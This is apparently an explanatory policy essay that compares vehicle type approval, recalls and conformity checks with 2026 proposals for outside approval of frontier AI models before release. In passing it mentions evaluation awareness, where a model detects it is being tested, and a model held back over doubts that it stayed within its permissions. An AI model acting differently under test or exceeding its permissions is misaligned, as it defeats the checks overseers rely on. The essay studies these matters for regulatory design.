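# Pre-market type approval as a model for releasing frontier AI systems

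## What type approval is and why it is proposed for frontier AI

Type approval (homologation) is an authority's decision, made before a product goes on sale, that its design meets the legal requirements. One decision covers every unit built to that design. Governments use type approval for mobile phones, marine equipment and medical equipment, and the European Union, Japan and many countries elsewhere use it for cars. In 2026, people inside and outside the AI industry proposed something similar for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model would have to pass an outside check before its developer could release it.

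### One car, from design to recall

A carmaker that wants to sell a new hatchback in Germany submits the design to the Federal Motor Transport Authority. This is Germany's approval authority, the public body that grants, amends or withdraws type approvals. A technical service, which is a testing organisation designated by the authority, then runs or witnesses tests on a sample, checking the brakes, lamps, crash behaviour and other features against written requirements. If the sample passes, the authority grants a certificate, and the carmaker builds and sells thousands of copies without officials testing each one. If a dangerous fault emerges later, the carmaker has to recall the cars it has already sold, which means repairing, replacing or withdrawing them.

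Under the international agreement on vehicle approvals (United Nations, 2016), the authority declares that the type conforms to the rules, and the manufacturer then certifies that each vehicle it sells is "identical with the approved product". Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the European Union's main law on the approval of cars, trucks and buses, the authority makes its statement in a type-approval certificate for the design, and the manufacturer makes its statement in a certificate of conformity for every vehicle. A test on a handful of prototypes supports a conclusion about the fifty-thousandth car only if that car matches them in every respect that matters. The checks on this match are called conformity of production.

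The law defines what counts as a match. Under the European Union regulation, a type is a group of vehicles that share at least the features listed in an annex, and it can include variants and versions. Approval therefore applies to a description and covers any car that fits it.

Authorities also test some products already on sale or in use (market surveillance), but on a modest scale. European type approval affects around 13 million passenger cars a year, according to *Type approval for vehicles* by the German car industry association (VDA). After the most recent reform, the German authority planned to inspect 70 vehicles a year in the medium term and 200 in the long term. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the tests before sale and from the maker's own control of its factories.

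### Self-certification and drug approval

The United States regulates car safety through self-certification instead of type approval. The manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks only after sale. In 1971 a Tennessee builder of tow-truck bodies wrote to NHTSA about the lack of any record that the agency had approved the position of some lamps. NHTSA replied that it does not "approve" vehicles or equipment at all, and that under a 1966 act manufacturers are responsible for meeting the rules and for certifying that they have.

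A manufacturer does not have to prove much before it certifies. SEMA, a trade association for makers of car accessories, tells its members that they need some reasonable basis for certifying, such as engineering analysis or computer simulation, but do not have to crash-test a car. Enforcement comes afterwards. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes a programme, running since 1968, in which the agency buys new cars from dealerships each year and has independent laboratories test them under contract. If a car appears to fail, the agency investigates, and the maker can examine the car and question the laboratory staff. If the evidence holds up, the agency indicates that the maker should start a recall, and it can take legal action if the maker does not.

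Both systems can enforce equally strict standards, but they differ in when the authority tests the car, and so in who bears the risk of a mistake until then. Under self-certification, a car that breaks the rules may be on the road for months before a contractor crash-tests one of the same model. But NHTSA buys its test cars from dealerships so that it tests what customers can buy, whereas approval authorities have traditionally tested prototypes that the maker supplied.

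Drug approval also comes before sale, but it requires a different kind of proof. A crash test has a fixed procedure and a pass mark, and the United Nations agreement requires every vehicle regulation to state its technical requirements and the test methods for demonstrating them. Drugs have no comparable pass mark. A drug company knows exactly what is in its pill but cannot predict from that what the pill will do in a sick person, so it gives the pill to people in clinical trials and records the benefits and harms. The regulator then judges whether the benefits outweigh the harms for a stated use. Some questions remain open even after approval. In a US Food and Drug Administration podcast on reform at the agency, officials spoke of a confirmatory trial or another "post-marketing commitment" at that stage.

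Drug approval takes far longer than testing a car. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline. He attributes part of the delay to a working assumption that candidates often do not work, and that those that do work often have serious safety problems.

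### The 1958 agreement and the European system

The international system of vehicle approval grew out of trade policy at least as much as concern for safety. European countries already had different mandatory technical requirements for cars, so a maker exporting to several countries had to satisfy each country's requirements separately. The United Nations' *Agreement Concerning the Adoption of Uniform Conditions of Approval* (1959), concluded in Geneva on 20 March 1958, addressed this problem for equipment and parts such as headlamps. Italy, the Netherlands, West Germany, France and Hungary had signed it by the end of June.

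It relies mainly on mutual recognition. A country that applies a given UN regulation must accept approvals that other participating countries have granted under it, and under the current UN text it may not demand further testing or paperwork. In exchange, each country can police the others' approvals. A country that finds products that do not match the approved type or the rules notifies the country that approved them, which must get the fault corrected. If the products fail a technical requirement, other countries may ban their sale in the meantime. If the fault is not corrected within three months, the approving country must suspend or withdraw the approval, unless it obtains a single extension of up to three more months.

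Approvals from different authorities are legally equal, but the parts trade does not regard all authorities as equally rigorous. Buyers treat a German approval mark as some insurance against poor quality. A scheme of this kind depends on trust in the most lenient authority as well as the strictest.

The agreement has spread well beyond Europe. According to the carmakers' international association, OICA (2015), it became global through a 1995 revision that aimed to bring in countries such as Japan, South Africa and Australia. By 2019 it had 56 parties and 149 regulations, according to *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*, a guide from UNECE, the UN commission that services the agreement. Members choose which regulations to apply. When Uzbekistan joined in October 2025, it declared that it would not apply eleven of them, as the Dutch treaty register, Verdragenbank, records.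 The United States has not joined. A separate 1998 agreement lets countries without type approval develop common technical rules, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Vehicle Regulations* explains.

In what is now the European Union, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 70/156/EEC* (1970) gave the same commercial reason: differing national requirements hindered trade. Later laws extended approval to the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer can now certify a type in one member country and sell it in all of them. A 2013 review, summarised in the European Commission's *Technical harmonisation*, found that the system had largely removed national differences in type approval, but that unsafe and non-compliant products were still on the market. In 2018 the Union adopted an overhaul that gave much more weight to checks after sale.

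### How developers make and release a frontier model

A frontier AI model consists of weights, the learned numbers that, with the software running them, determine what the model does. In training, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text, code and images, compares its predictions with the real data, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of chips. The resulting model has abilities that its developers did not individually design, and they discover many of them only by testing.

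Developers next fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They combine this with training by trial and reward to get a model that follows instructions, works through long tasks and refuses certain requests. The refusals are part of the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from causing or assisting harm. Refusals depend on the model's weights, while filters and monitoring operate outside them. A filter is usually a separate program that screens what users ask and what the model answers, so a company can replace it overnight without changing the model. Before release, developers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

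Developers offer most of the strongest models to the public as hosted services. The weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can change the model for every customer at once, or switch it off. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Users can then leave out the filters and train away the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

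A car factory has to make sure that later units don't gradually drift from the approved sample. This problem almost disappears for AI models because copies of a weights file are exact. Differences from the approved model come from deliberate changes, which developers and users can make quickly and often at little cost.

### The proposals of 2026 and three difficulties

Amodei published his essay in June 2026. He had earlier favoured transparency laws because he thought nobody could yet say what form the dangers would take, and rules written too soon might miss them. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, one of his company's models, made the risks to cybersecurity plain. He wrote that the best analogy, "at least at the current stage", is to cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He asked for regulation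 modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs in the United States. The regulation would require outside testing and let the government block a release. He also expects the analogy to stop fitting, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, proposes drug regulation as the model. On a podcast broadcast on 6 October 2026, he argued that companies should have to convince an authority that a product is safe before releasing it, as drug makers must, which he said costs them around a billion dollars. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the episode, notes that OpenAI had just held back its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within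 its permissions. OpenAI was applying its own release gate, a point at which a model is held until it meets a stated condition, whereas Hinton wants companies to have to prove safety to an outside body. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese business site's summary of the same conversation, the idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators that he attended.

After Senate hearings in May 2023, the AI Now Institute's *Amy Kapczynski on an old idea getting new attention* (2023) was already calling an "FDA for AI" an old idea. More than three years later, Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) presented it as new and asked what it would take for an AI system to be approved. Different people are now asking for it, and they think little time remains. In what he called a guess, Hinton said that matters would be far worse within a year or two (reported by IT之家). A review as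 long as drug approval would take several times that long, which is one reason to look at how vehicle authorities approve complicated products faster.

Both proposals focus on release. Vehicle approval depends just as much on what happens to the product afterwards, and there AI models differ from cars in three ways.

When a carmaker changes an approved design, the authority can grant an extension, which amends the existing approval to cover the change, usually after new tests. AI developers update their models continuously, and a hosted model may get new training, filters or tools many times between two versions of a car. Type approval for AI would need to specify how large a change should send the developer back to the authority, and who decides whether a change is large enough.

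The European Union regulation makes one manufacturer responsible for all aspects of an approval, even if that firm is not directly involved in every stage of design and construction. But people other than the developer fine-tune AI models after release, and someone who downloads and retrains an open-weight model may have no connection with the developer. It is unclear whether the original approval would reveal much about the altered model, or who would be responsible for any harm it caused.

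Models also have no fixed physical specification. An inspector can measure a car's wheelbase and compare it with the approval documents. A model's weights identify it exactly, but an inspector cannot read its conduct from them, and even harmless retraining changes them. An authority could instead define the approved type by evaluation results, but it is unclear whether these are stable and complete enough to do what dimensions and masses do for a car. This is probably the hardest of the three problems, because a workable answer would also help settle when an updated or fine-tuned model still counts as the approved one.

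The evidence on all of this comes from several sources. Statutes and UN regulations show where vehicle law draws the line between a changed car and a new one. Volkswagen's diesel cars and Boeing's 737 MAX, the two best-documented failures of approval, show how such rules can fail in practice. Recall records show how many faults got past approval or self-certification. For AI, experiments can measure how far an update or fine-tuning shifts a model's behaviour. They can also reveal evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which would undermine any approval based on testing. Governments in China and the United States have run release reviews of actual models, which are closer to a trial of the proposal than any analogy with cars. Theoretical argument matters most where nothing has been tried yet, especially on how a general duty to obtain approval would affect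 the pace and openness of AI development.

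## How a vehicle type is specified, tested and approved

### Type, variant and version

European Union law divides cars into types, types into variants, and variants into versions. Two passenger cars belong to the same type if they come from the same manufacturer and share the design and assembly of the essential parts of the body structure. A petrol hatchback and an electric one with the same body can therefore be one type. A saloon and a coupé can also be one type if the manufacturer shows that they share the floor and the main structure in front of the windscreen.

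Variants divide a type by its larger mechanical features. All cars of one variant have the same number of side doors (or the same body style, where a type includes several), the same kind of energy supply, the same arrangement of cylinders if they burn fuel, and the same number of driven and steered axles. Versions divide a variant further by maximum laden mass, engine capacity, power, fuel, number of seats, noise, exhaust class and consumption. The manufacturer must give each combination of variant and version a unique code of up to 75 characters. If one version's approval becomes invalid, the rest of the type keeps its approval.

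A technical regulation can define a vehicle type in its own way, because two cars with the same body shell may crash differently. UN Regulation 94, on frontal collisions, groups vehicles that have no essential difference that could worsen the result of its crash test. The current text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 94 de las Naciones Unidas* (2026), lists the relevant features, including the car's length, width and unladen mass; the structure and materials ahead of the driver's seat; the shape of the cabin and its restraint systems; the position of the engine; and the location of the drive battery.

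A list of features defines each vehicle type and allows a test on one car to count for all its copies. The list covers the features that engineers know affect the result, so a car that matches on all of them should perform like the one tested. If the list omitted an important feature, the approval would extend to cars that might perform quite differently in a crash. To define an AI model's type in the same way, an authority would need to know which features of a model determine its dangerous behaviour, and even developers mostly lack that knowledge.

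### From application to certificate

A manufacturer chooses one approval authority in one member country to apply to, and cannot try elsewhere after a failure. In the application, the manufacturer must declare that no other authority has refused or withdrawn approval for the type, and that it has not abandoned an earlier application for it. An authority must also reject a design resubmitted under a new name or with changes too small to make it a new type.

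The manufacturer submits an information folder with its application. The folder contains drawings, photographs, data and a standard form describing the vehicle, with enough detail for the authority to identify the type. The authority and its technical service can demand access to the vehicle's software and algorithms. They can also ask how the manufacturer developed a system, so that they understand it well enough to decide which tests to run.

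The European Union regulation contains few technical limits. An annex lists the acts that a vehicle must satisfy, such as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which covers general safety and the protection of occupants, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. A manufacturer can collect certificates for individual systems and components before applying for the whole vehicle, or apply for everything at once. Some components work only in combination with other parts of the vehicle. Their certificates must state the conditions for fitting them, and the authority checks that those conditions are met when it approves the vehicle.

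Technical services then test vehicles that are representative of the type. Testing every version would be slow and expensive, so they look for the least favourable one. Regulation 94, for example, requires that people be able to get out of the car after the crash test. The technical service has to assess this either for every configuration or for the worst one, taking account of the number of doors on each side and the position of the steering wheel. Testing only the worst configuration works only if engineers can tell in advance which one it is. They often can with cars, because at the same speed a heavier version of the same body hits the barrier with more energy.

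Two provisions make it harder to design a car just to pass the test. Where a test procedure allows a range of values for a setting, the technical service may pick any of them. The law also bans strategies that make a vehicle perform differently during testing so that it breaks the rules in normal use. This ban became important because of the Volkswagen diesel scandal. Computer simulation can replace some physical tests if the manufacturer requests it and the authority agrees.

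A type that passes the tests gets a certificate only if the authority has verified that the manufacturer has arrangements for building every later car to the approved design. The authority must also refuse even a type that meets every requirement if it finds the design seriously dangerous to people or the environment. It then sends its reasons and evidence to the other authorities and to the European Commission, the Union's executive. This power matters for AI because the people who write tests for a new technology are bound to miss some dangers. Without it, an authority would have to approve an AI model that passed the required evaluations even if its staff had found a serious hazard by other means.

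The type-approval certificate comes with the information folder, the test results, a completed specimen of the certificate of conformity, and the signatures of the people who may sign that document for individual cars. These people must be employees with the authority to bind the manufacturer legally. The certificate of conformity describes the car's main characteristics and performance and gives its date of manufacture. Since 5 July 2026 manufacturers have had to supply it as electronic data, which member countries must let the public look up by vehicle identification number.

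After approval, the authority keeps checking production. It takes samples at the factory and inspects or tests them as often as the technical acts require, or at least every three years if the acts set no interval. Under Regulation 94, the authority normally verifies a factory's control methods every two years. Where a test allows a range of settings, the authority or technical service must now choose the settings at random. If the cars no longer match the approved type, the authority must get production corrected or withdraw the approval.

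Changes to the design go through a separate amendment procedure. Even if the maker changes nothing, the authority must check a passenger car type against all the relevant rules seven years after its file was last updated. It does not have to repeat the tests.

### The frontal crash test in UN Regulation 94

Regulation 94 applies to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg and light vans of up to 2,500 kg. The laboratory crashes the car at 56 km/h into a crushable barrier fixed to a rigid block. The barrier overlaps only 40% of the car's width, so one side of the front structure takes most of the load, as it does when two cars collide head-on but slightly out of line. Each front seat holds a Hybrid III dummy, which is the size of an average man and fitted with instruments.

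Sensors in the dummies record what happens to each part of the body. The main limits in the current text are as follows.

| Part of the body | Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Head performance criterion | 1,000 |
| Head | Acceleration lasting more than 3 milliseconds | 80 g |
| Neck | Backward bending moment | 57 Nm |
| Chest | Compression | 42 mm |
| Chest | Viscous criterion (speed of compression times relative depth) | 1.0 m/s |
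| Knee | Sliding of the joint | 15 mm |
| Shin | Compressive force | 8 kN |
| Shin | Tibia index (bending and compression combined) | 1.3 |

The regulation also sets limits on neck tension, neck shear and thigh bone force that vary with how long the load lasts.

The head performance criterion combines the strength of a blow with its duration. The laboratory takes the average acceleration of the head between two moments, in multiples of gravity (g), raises it to the power of 2.5, and multiplies the result by the time between them in seconds:

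HPC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

It then uses the start and end times that give the highest score. A steady 60 g for 36 milliseconds scores almost exactly 1,000. Doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by more than five, while doubling the duration only doubles it. The exponent comes from laboratory research on how hard a blow the human head can withstand, and for how long.

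Other conditions concern the car. After the crash, the steering wheel must not have moved more than 80 mm upwards or 100 mm backwards. No door may open during the impact. Afterwards, the staff must be able to open at least one door for each row of seats without tools, release the belts with no more than 60 newtons of force, and lift the dummies out without adjusting the seats. Fuel must not leak faster than 30 grams a minute. In an electric car, the drive battery must stay attached and show no sign of fire or explosion for an hour. The car must meet every condition that applies to it, so an excellent head result cannot make up for a failing chest result.

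An authority can use this test because it produces numbers that another laboratory can check. The annexes specify how to seat the dummies, what the barrier consists of and how to process the sensor signals. The 40% overlap depends on a definition of the car's width, which excludes its mirrors. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2016 amendment extended the exclusion to cameras that replace mirrors. Under the European rules, a vehicle counts as non-compliant if authorities cannot reproduce the information that the manufacturer supplied about it.

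The pass mark settles most disputes about a test result, and regulators can tighten it without designing a new test. In the same 2016 revision cycle, they lowered the limit for chest compression from 50 mm to 42 mm. When requirements change, countries normally give manufacturers time to adapt. From September 2027, countries that apply Regulation 94 no longer have to accept new approvals granted under its older versions, but they must still accept many approvals granted before then.

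These numbers are useful mainly because they are linked to injury. Researchers know roughly what compressing a chest by 42 mm does to ribs and organs. The link is imperfect, but researchers can test it. TRL, a British transport research organisation, analysed individual accidents to see how well the Regulation 94 test represents real ones, and a separate TRL report examined how well the Hybrid III dummy predicts injury. A car can pass the legal test and still protect a small or elderly driver poorly. Euro NCAP, which publishes crash ratings for car buyers, has gone beyond that test. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* describes procedures for 2026 that add milder and more severe impacts and aim to protect people whose stature differs from that of the dummies used in regulation.

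AI evaluations can also have fixed procedures, numerical scores and pass marks, but they mostly lack an equivalent of the research on ribs and skulls. If a model answers 70% of a set of questions about dangerous chemistry, the score is exact, but its relation to the number of people who might be harmed is largely guesswork. An authority could still set a threshold at 70%, but it would have much less reason to believe that a model scoring 65% was acceptable.

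### Performance rules, design rules and new technology

Regulation 94 mainly sets performance requirements. For example, it limits the force on the shin but does not prescribe a grade of steel or a number of airbags, so engineers can decide how to stay below the limit. For protection against electric shock after a crash, the UNECE text gives makers four options: the voltage falls to a safe level within a minute, too little energy remains to cause harm, barriers prevent contact with live parts, or the insulation has enough resistance.

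A design requirement fixes the feature itself, such as where a lamp must sit on the body. An inspector can check the feature with a tape measure, but the requirement can rule out a better design invented after the rule was written. Some rules combine both kinds of requirement. For example, some heavy passenger vehicles based on vans count as meeting Regulation 94 without its crash test if they pass a different frontal test under UN Regulation 137 and the positions of their seats and axles meet certain geometric limits. One way to meet these limits is to have an angle of more than 22 degrees between a horizontal plane and a line from the front axle to the driver's seating point.

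Performance requirements seem the more natural choice for AI, since no regulator knows which architecture or training method would make a model safe. But approval then depends entirely on the test, and if the test is badly chosen, an inspector has few other ways to judge whether an AI model is safe.

The European Union regulation provides an exemption for new technology that is safe but conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer has to explain why the technology is incompatible with a rule, describe its effects on safety and the environment, and present test results proving that it offers at least as much protection as the rule would. The national authority can grant the approval only with the Commission's authorisation.

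While the Commission decides, the authority may grant a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country, though other countries can choose to accept it. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later, and countries that had accepted it may still admit cars built before then. If the Commission agrees, it can attach restrictions, including a cap on the number of vehicles, but the approval must last at least three years. The Commission must also immediately start adapting the general rule to the new technology, or propose an amendment if the rule is a UN regulation.

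This exemption procedure looks attractive for AI, where the technology changes faster than the law. It limits the number of vehicles and the territory where the approval applies, and it includes a duty to turn what the authorities learn into permanent requirements. But the maker of an unusual steering system can compare its safety with the protection that the ordinary steering rule provides. Frontier models have no established rule to use as a baseline, so an AI law that borrowed the exemption would first have to choose one.

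### Who does the testing, and who pays

Member countries charge approval fees to the manufacturer that applies, so manufacturers fund their own examinations. A technical service that needs carmakers' business therefore has a reason to be lenient. The law allows this arrangement but includes rules meant to control its effects.

A technical service may not design, build, supply or maintain the vehicles it assesses, and must be free of financial pressure that could influence its results. If it finds that a manufacturer has broken the rules, it must tell the authority, which must refuse the certificate until the manufacturer corrects the problem. The authority may watch the tests. Before the authority designates a technical service, either a national accreditation body examines the applicant or the authority does so with officials from at least two other countries and the Commission. A designation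 lasts no more than five years, and the authority must visit the technical service's premises and reassess it at least every 30 months. The Commission can also investigate a technical service and, if the responsible country fails to act, restrict or end its designation.

European Union legislators were as concerned about the competence of technical services as about their honesty. They wrote in the preamble that technical progress had increased the risk that these services would be unable to test new technologies properly, and gave this as a reason to designate them only for limited periods. The concern is stronger for AI, where a tester that was competent two years ago may have little idea how to examine a current model.

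The independence rules have exceptions. An organisation that belongs to an industry association can qualify if it demonstrates that it has no conflict of interest. A manufacturer can have its own in-house technical service for certain tests, provided that an accreditation body has approved it and that it is separate from design and production. This arrangement is more reasonable when the test has a fixed procedure, because outsiders can repeat the test and discover a false result. It would be much weaker for AI evaluations that depend on the tester's skill and persistence, since a developer's staff could fail to find a dangerous ability by not trying very hard.

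### Checks on cars already on the market

The 2018 overhaul requires each member country to carry out market surveillance tests on at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there in the previous year, and never fewer than five. The 70 annual inspections that the German authority planned match the quota for 2.8 million registrations. Across the Union, the quota comes to about 250 tests for every ten million vehicles registered. In countries that carry out more than five tests, at least a fifth of the required minimum must be emissions tests comparable to those used for approval.

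With so few tests, the authorities can catch a widespread fault only if they choose the cars well. They must consider known risks, substantiated complaints and results from recognised outside testers. Like the approval authority, they can demand access to software and algorithms. A country must also keep its surveillance staff separate from the staff who grant approvals, even if both work in the same organisation, because officials who approved a car may be reluctant to find fault with it.

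The Commission also tests cars at its own expense. It can select cars from production, paying the manufacturer fair compensation, or test registered cars if the registration holders agree. If it hires a technical service, it must use a different one from the one that did the original approval test. Manufacturers must provide all the settings needed to repeat that test, and the Commission must publish its findings with the manufacturer's name. Independent groups can also get test data if they have adequate laboratories and a legitimate interest in public safety or the environment.

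The Commission must also assess each active approval authority, normally once every five years. The assessment includes a random sample of the approvals the authority has granted, but the visit to its premises may not exceed three days. These assessments give some protection against manufacturers seeking out the most lenient authority, although three days is a short visit for an authority that may have issued many certificates.

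A manufacturer whose cars do not conform must correct, withdraw or recall them. The Commission can also fine it up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle, unless a member country has already penalised the same infringement. The fine must reflect the number of vehicles concerned, and for 50,000 cars the maximum would be €1.5 billion. A hosted AI model has no comparable units, so a regulator would have to base the fine on something else, such as users or revenue.

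Member countries set their own penalties for false declarations, falsified test results and withheld technical data. A 2024 amendment added to these offences designing and building vehicles with devices or strategies that make them falsely appear to comply. An approval based on false or withheld information becomes invalid if the authority would have refused it on the true facts.

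## How vehicle rules treat new model years, conversions and tuned cars

Carmakers usually change a design while they are selling it. They switch suppliers, add engine options and restyle the interior, and each time someone has to decide whether the old approval still covers the car. After the sale, converters and owners make further changes.

### Revision, extension and new approval

The European Union regulation requires manufacturers to tell the authority that granted the approval, without delay, about any change to the particulars in the approval file, even a trivial one. They do not have to report changes to things the file does not describe. If it does not mention the colour of the seat fabric, for example, they can change the colour without telling anyone.

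The authority treats the amendment as a revision if the type still meets the requirements and no test needs repeating. It then reissues the affected pages, marked with the date and nature of the change. The amendment is an extension if further inspections or tests are needed, if information on the certificate itself has changed, or if new legal requirements have begun to apply to the type. The authority then issues an updated certificate with the next extension number and the reason for the extension. If an extension cannot cover the change, the authority must refuse to amend the approval and ask the manufacturer to apply for a new one.

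Only the authority that granted an approval can amend it, so the manufacturer cannot take a change to a more lenient one. But that authority must judge whether the change could affect a test result before anyone has run the test.

### A new trim part, a new engine and a new body

A petrol hatchback with an unladen mass of 1,400 kg, for example, has a whole-vehicle approval and also an approval for side impacts under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 95* (2026). In the side-impact test, a trolley with a crushable front hits the side of the car, and a dummy in the front seat records the effects. The dummy's ribs may not compress by more than 42 mm, and the force on its pelvis may not exceed 6 kN. Like Regulation 94, Regulation 95 defines a vehicle type by the features that could worsen the result of its own test. For Regulation 95, these include the structure of the side walls, the interior fittings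 and the type of front seat.

If the manufacturer replaces a decorative strip on the dashboard, the change is unlikely to have an appreciable effect on a side impact. The authority can therefore treat it as a revision, with no new crash test. A new inner door panel is also a trim part, but it sits between the door and the dummy's ribs, so the technical service may require a partial test. UNECE allows this when a change does not justify repeating the whole crash test. If a test is required, the change becomes an extension.

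The manufacturer next adds a larger petrol engine. This makes the car a new version of the same type, or a new variant if the cylinder arrangement changes, so the whole-vehicle approval needs an extension. The technical service has to measure what the engine affects, including at least exhaust emissions, fuel consumption and noise.

Weight largely determines whether it also has to repeat the side-impact test. Regulation 95 uses a reference mass, which is the unladen mass plus 100 kg for the dummy and its instruments, or 1,500 kg for this hatchback. A change of more than 8%, or 120 kg, requires a full repeat if the authority judges that it would markedly affect the result. An engine that adds 50 kg is well under that limit, but an electric version with 300 kg of extra batteries exceeds it.

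The electric version must also meet battery and shock-protection requirements like those in Regulation 94. Under Regulation 95, which covers side impacts, the battery's location is one of the features that define a type. The electric hatchback could therefore count as the same type for whole-vehicle approval but as a new type for side impacts.

Finally, the manufacturer gives the car a new body structure. This normally makes it a new type, so the authority cannot extend the old whole-vehicle approval unless the new body qualifies for the exception that covers saloons and coupés. The manufacturer has to apply for a new approval, and the technical service has to repeat the side-impact test. Components with their own approvals, such as headlamps, keep them and do not need retesting.

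### When an approval lapses

Authorities must check an approval seven years after the latest update to its file, or ten years for buses, heavier trucks and trailers. Every revision or extension restarts this period, so a manufacturer that updates a model every few years may never face the check.

An approval also becomes invalid when new requirements become mandatory for all new vehicles and the authority cannot extend the approval to cover them. If the manufacturer permanently stops making cars of that type, the approval ends for new production. The European Union regulation presumes this has happened when no car of the type has been produced for two years. Dealers can still sell the remaining cars until new requirements prohibit their sale.

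New requirements usually have two deadlines, according to *Automotive Omnibus* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit road safety group. Newly approved types must comply from the first deadline, and all new vehicles sold must comply from the second, usually two years later, even if authorities approved the model long before. Some cars built under the old rules are still unsold at the second deadline.

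The regulation calls these end-of-series vehicles. A manufacturer can ask each country for permission to sell them, giving the technical or economic reasons why the vehicles cannot meet the new requirements. The country has three months to decide whether to agree and how many vehicles to admit. Permission lasts up to 12 months after the approval expired, or 18 months for vehicles that a second company completed. A country can cap the number of cars at 10% of those of the types concerned that entered service there in the previous year, or at 100 if that is higher. It can instead admit only cars whose certificates of conformity had been valid for at least three months before the new rules ended them.

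In 2026, some members of the European Parliament proposed removing all these limits, so that any car with a valid certificate on the day it was built could be sold indefinitely. Germany had also suggested, in comments to the Council of the EU, that deleting the end-of-series rules might reduce redundant bureaucracy. ETSC objected that manufacturers could build up stocks just before a new safety rule took effect. It cited the unusually high number of cars submitted to Euro NCAP in 2025, just before its tests changed, as evidence that manufacturers plan around deadlines. This makes strategic timing plausible, but sending a car for testing early costs far less than storing thousands of unsold ones. The wider package of vehicle rules passed the Parliament's committees on 4 November 2026, with a full Parliament vote due in December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules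 to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026).

The second deadline matters more for AI than the rules on leftover stock, because AI developers have no unsold stock. The European carmakers' association has asked for new requirements to apply only to new types. ETSC replies that types commonly stay in production for six to eight years, so a new safety feature would take that long to reach every new car. An AI law without a second deadline would have the same weakness, because developers could keep offering a model approved under the old requirements for as long as customers wanted it.

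### Approval by model year in the United States

American carmakers certify the safety of their own cars, but they need government approval for exhaust emissions before sale. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a certificate of conformity for each test group and model year. In Europe, the manufacturer issues the document of that name. A test group consists of vehicles whose emissions should be similar because, for example, their engines are close in size and have the same cylinder arrangement. The manufacturer tests the vehicle in the group that it expects to be least likely to meet the standards.

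Under the Clean Air Act, a certificate lasts no more than a year, so a manufacturer has to apply again even for a car that it has not changed. The EPA lets the manufacturer reuse test data from a similar vehicle that it certified earlier, if the data still represent the new vehicle, so the yearly application for an unchanged car can be mostly paperwork.

Changes during the year follow rules much like the European ones. To add a car line that belongs to a certified test group but was missing from the original application, a manufacturer must notify the agency, describe the new vehicle in full and test a representative vehicle, according to the federal rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Addition of a vehicle after certification* (2026). For heavy vehicles, eCFR's *Amending applications for certification* allows a manufacturer to add new configurations to an existing certificate at any time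 before the model year ends, as long as it amends its application first.

An older rule, *Changes to a vehicle or engine covered by certification* in the Code of Federal Regulations, dealt with changes to cars already in production. Manufacturers had to notify the agency before changing any listed parameter, unless they chose a separate procedure. The agency then decided whether the certificate still covered the vehicle, based on the manufacturer's description and any tests the agency required or ran itself.

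The main difference from Europe is that an American certificate expires automatically and the manufacturer has to ask for another, whereas a European approval continues until something ends it. An expiry date could be more useful for AI models than for cars. Researchers keep finding new ways to make models misbehave, so a model that passed last year's tests might fail this year's even if its weights had not changed. But an authority would gain little from annual renewal if it let developers resubmit old results.

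### Vans finished by a second company

Many vans leave the factory incomplete. The first manufacturer builds a cab and chassis, and another company turns it into an ambulance, a motorhome or a refrigerated truck. Under the European Union regulation, the second company also counts as a manufacturer, and the vehicle goes through multi-stage approval. The procedure also covers complete vehicles that another manufacturer later converts.

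Each company is responsible for what it builds or adds. A converter is not responsible for parts that an authority approved at an earlier stage, unless it modifies them so much that their approval becomes invalid. If a converter bolts a refrigerated box to the chassis and leaves the brakes alone, the brake approval normally remains valid. If it alters the brakes enough to require a retest, the technical service retests only the parts of the system that the converter modified or affected. A converter whose work moves the vehicle into another legal category, such as from goods van to passenger vehicle, must also meet that category's requirements.

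Before granting approval at any stage, the authority must make sure that the companies have suitable arrangements for exchanging documents and information. The first manufacturer must tell the second about any change that may affect an approval. It must do so as soon as it receives an extension for that change, and no later than the day it starts building the changed vehicle.

The paperwork also lets an inspector trace a fault to the company responsible. The vehicle keeps its original identification number throughout, and each later manufacturer attaches a plate with its own name, the stage of approval and any changed weight limits. The second company describes only its own additions and changes in its certificate of conformity, and attaches the first company's certificate.

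Some alterations are too minor to need a new approval. A company can add storage racks to a van's cargo area without one if the owner can remove them without special tools and they affect nothing in the existing approval except the van's actual weight. An importer or dealer legally becomes a manufacturer, even if it doesn't intend to, when it sells a vehicle under its own name or modifies it so that it may no longer meet the requirements.

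Multi-stage approval is probably the closest equivalent in vehicle law to one company fine-tuning another company's AI model. It makes responsibility clear, because whoever changes an approved property has to get it approved again. It would suit a business that fine-tunes a hosted model under contract with the developer, but it fits open-weight models badly, because their developers may not know who has downloaded them and so cannot warn those people about changes or faults.

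### One-off and tuned cars

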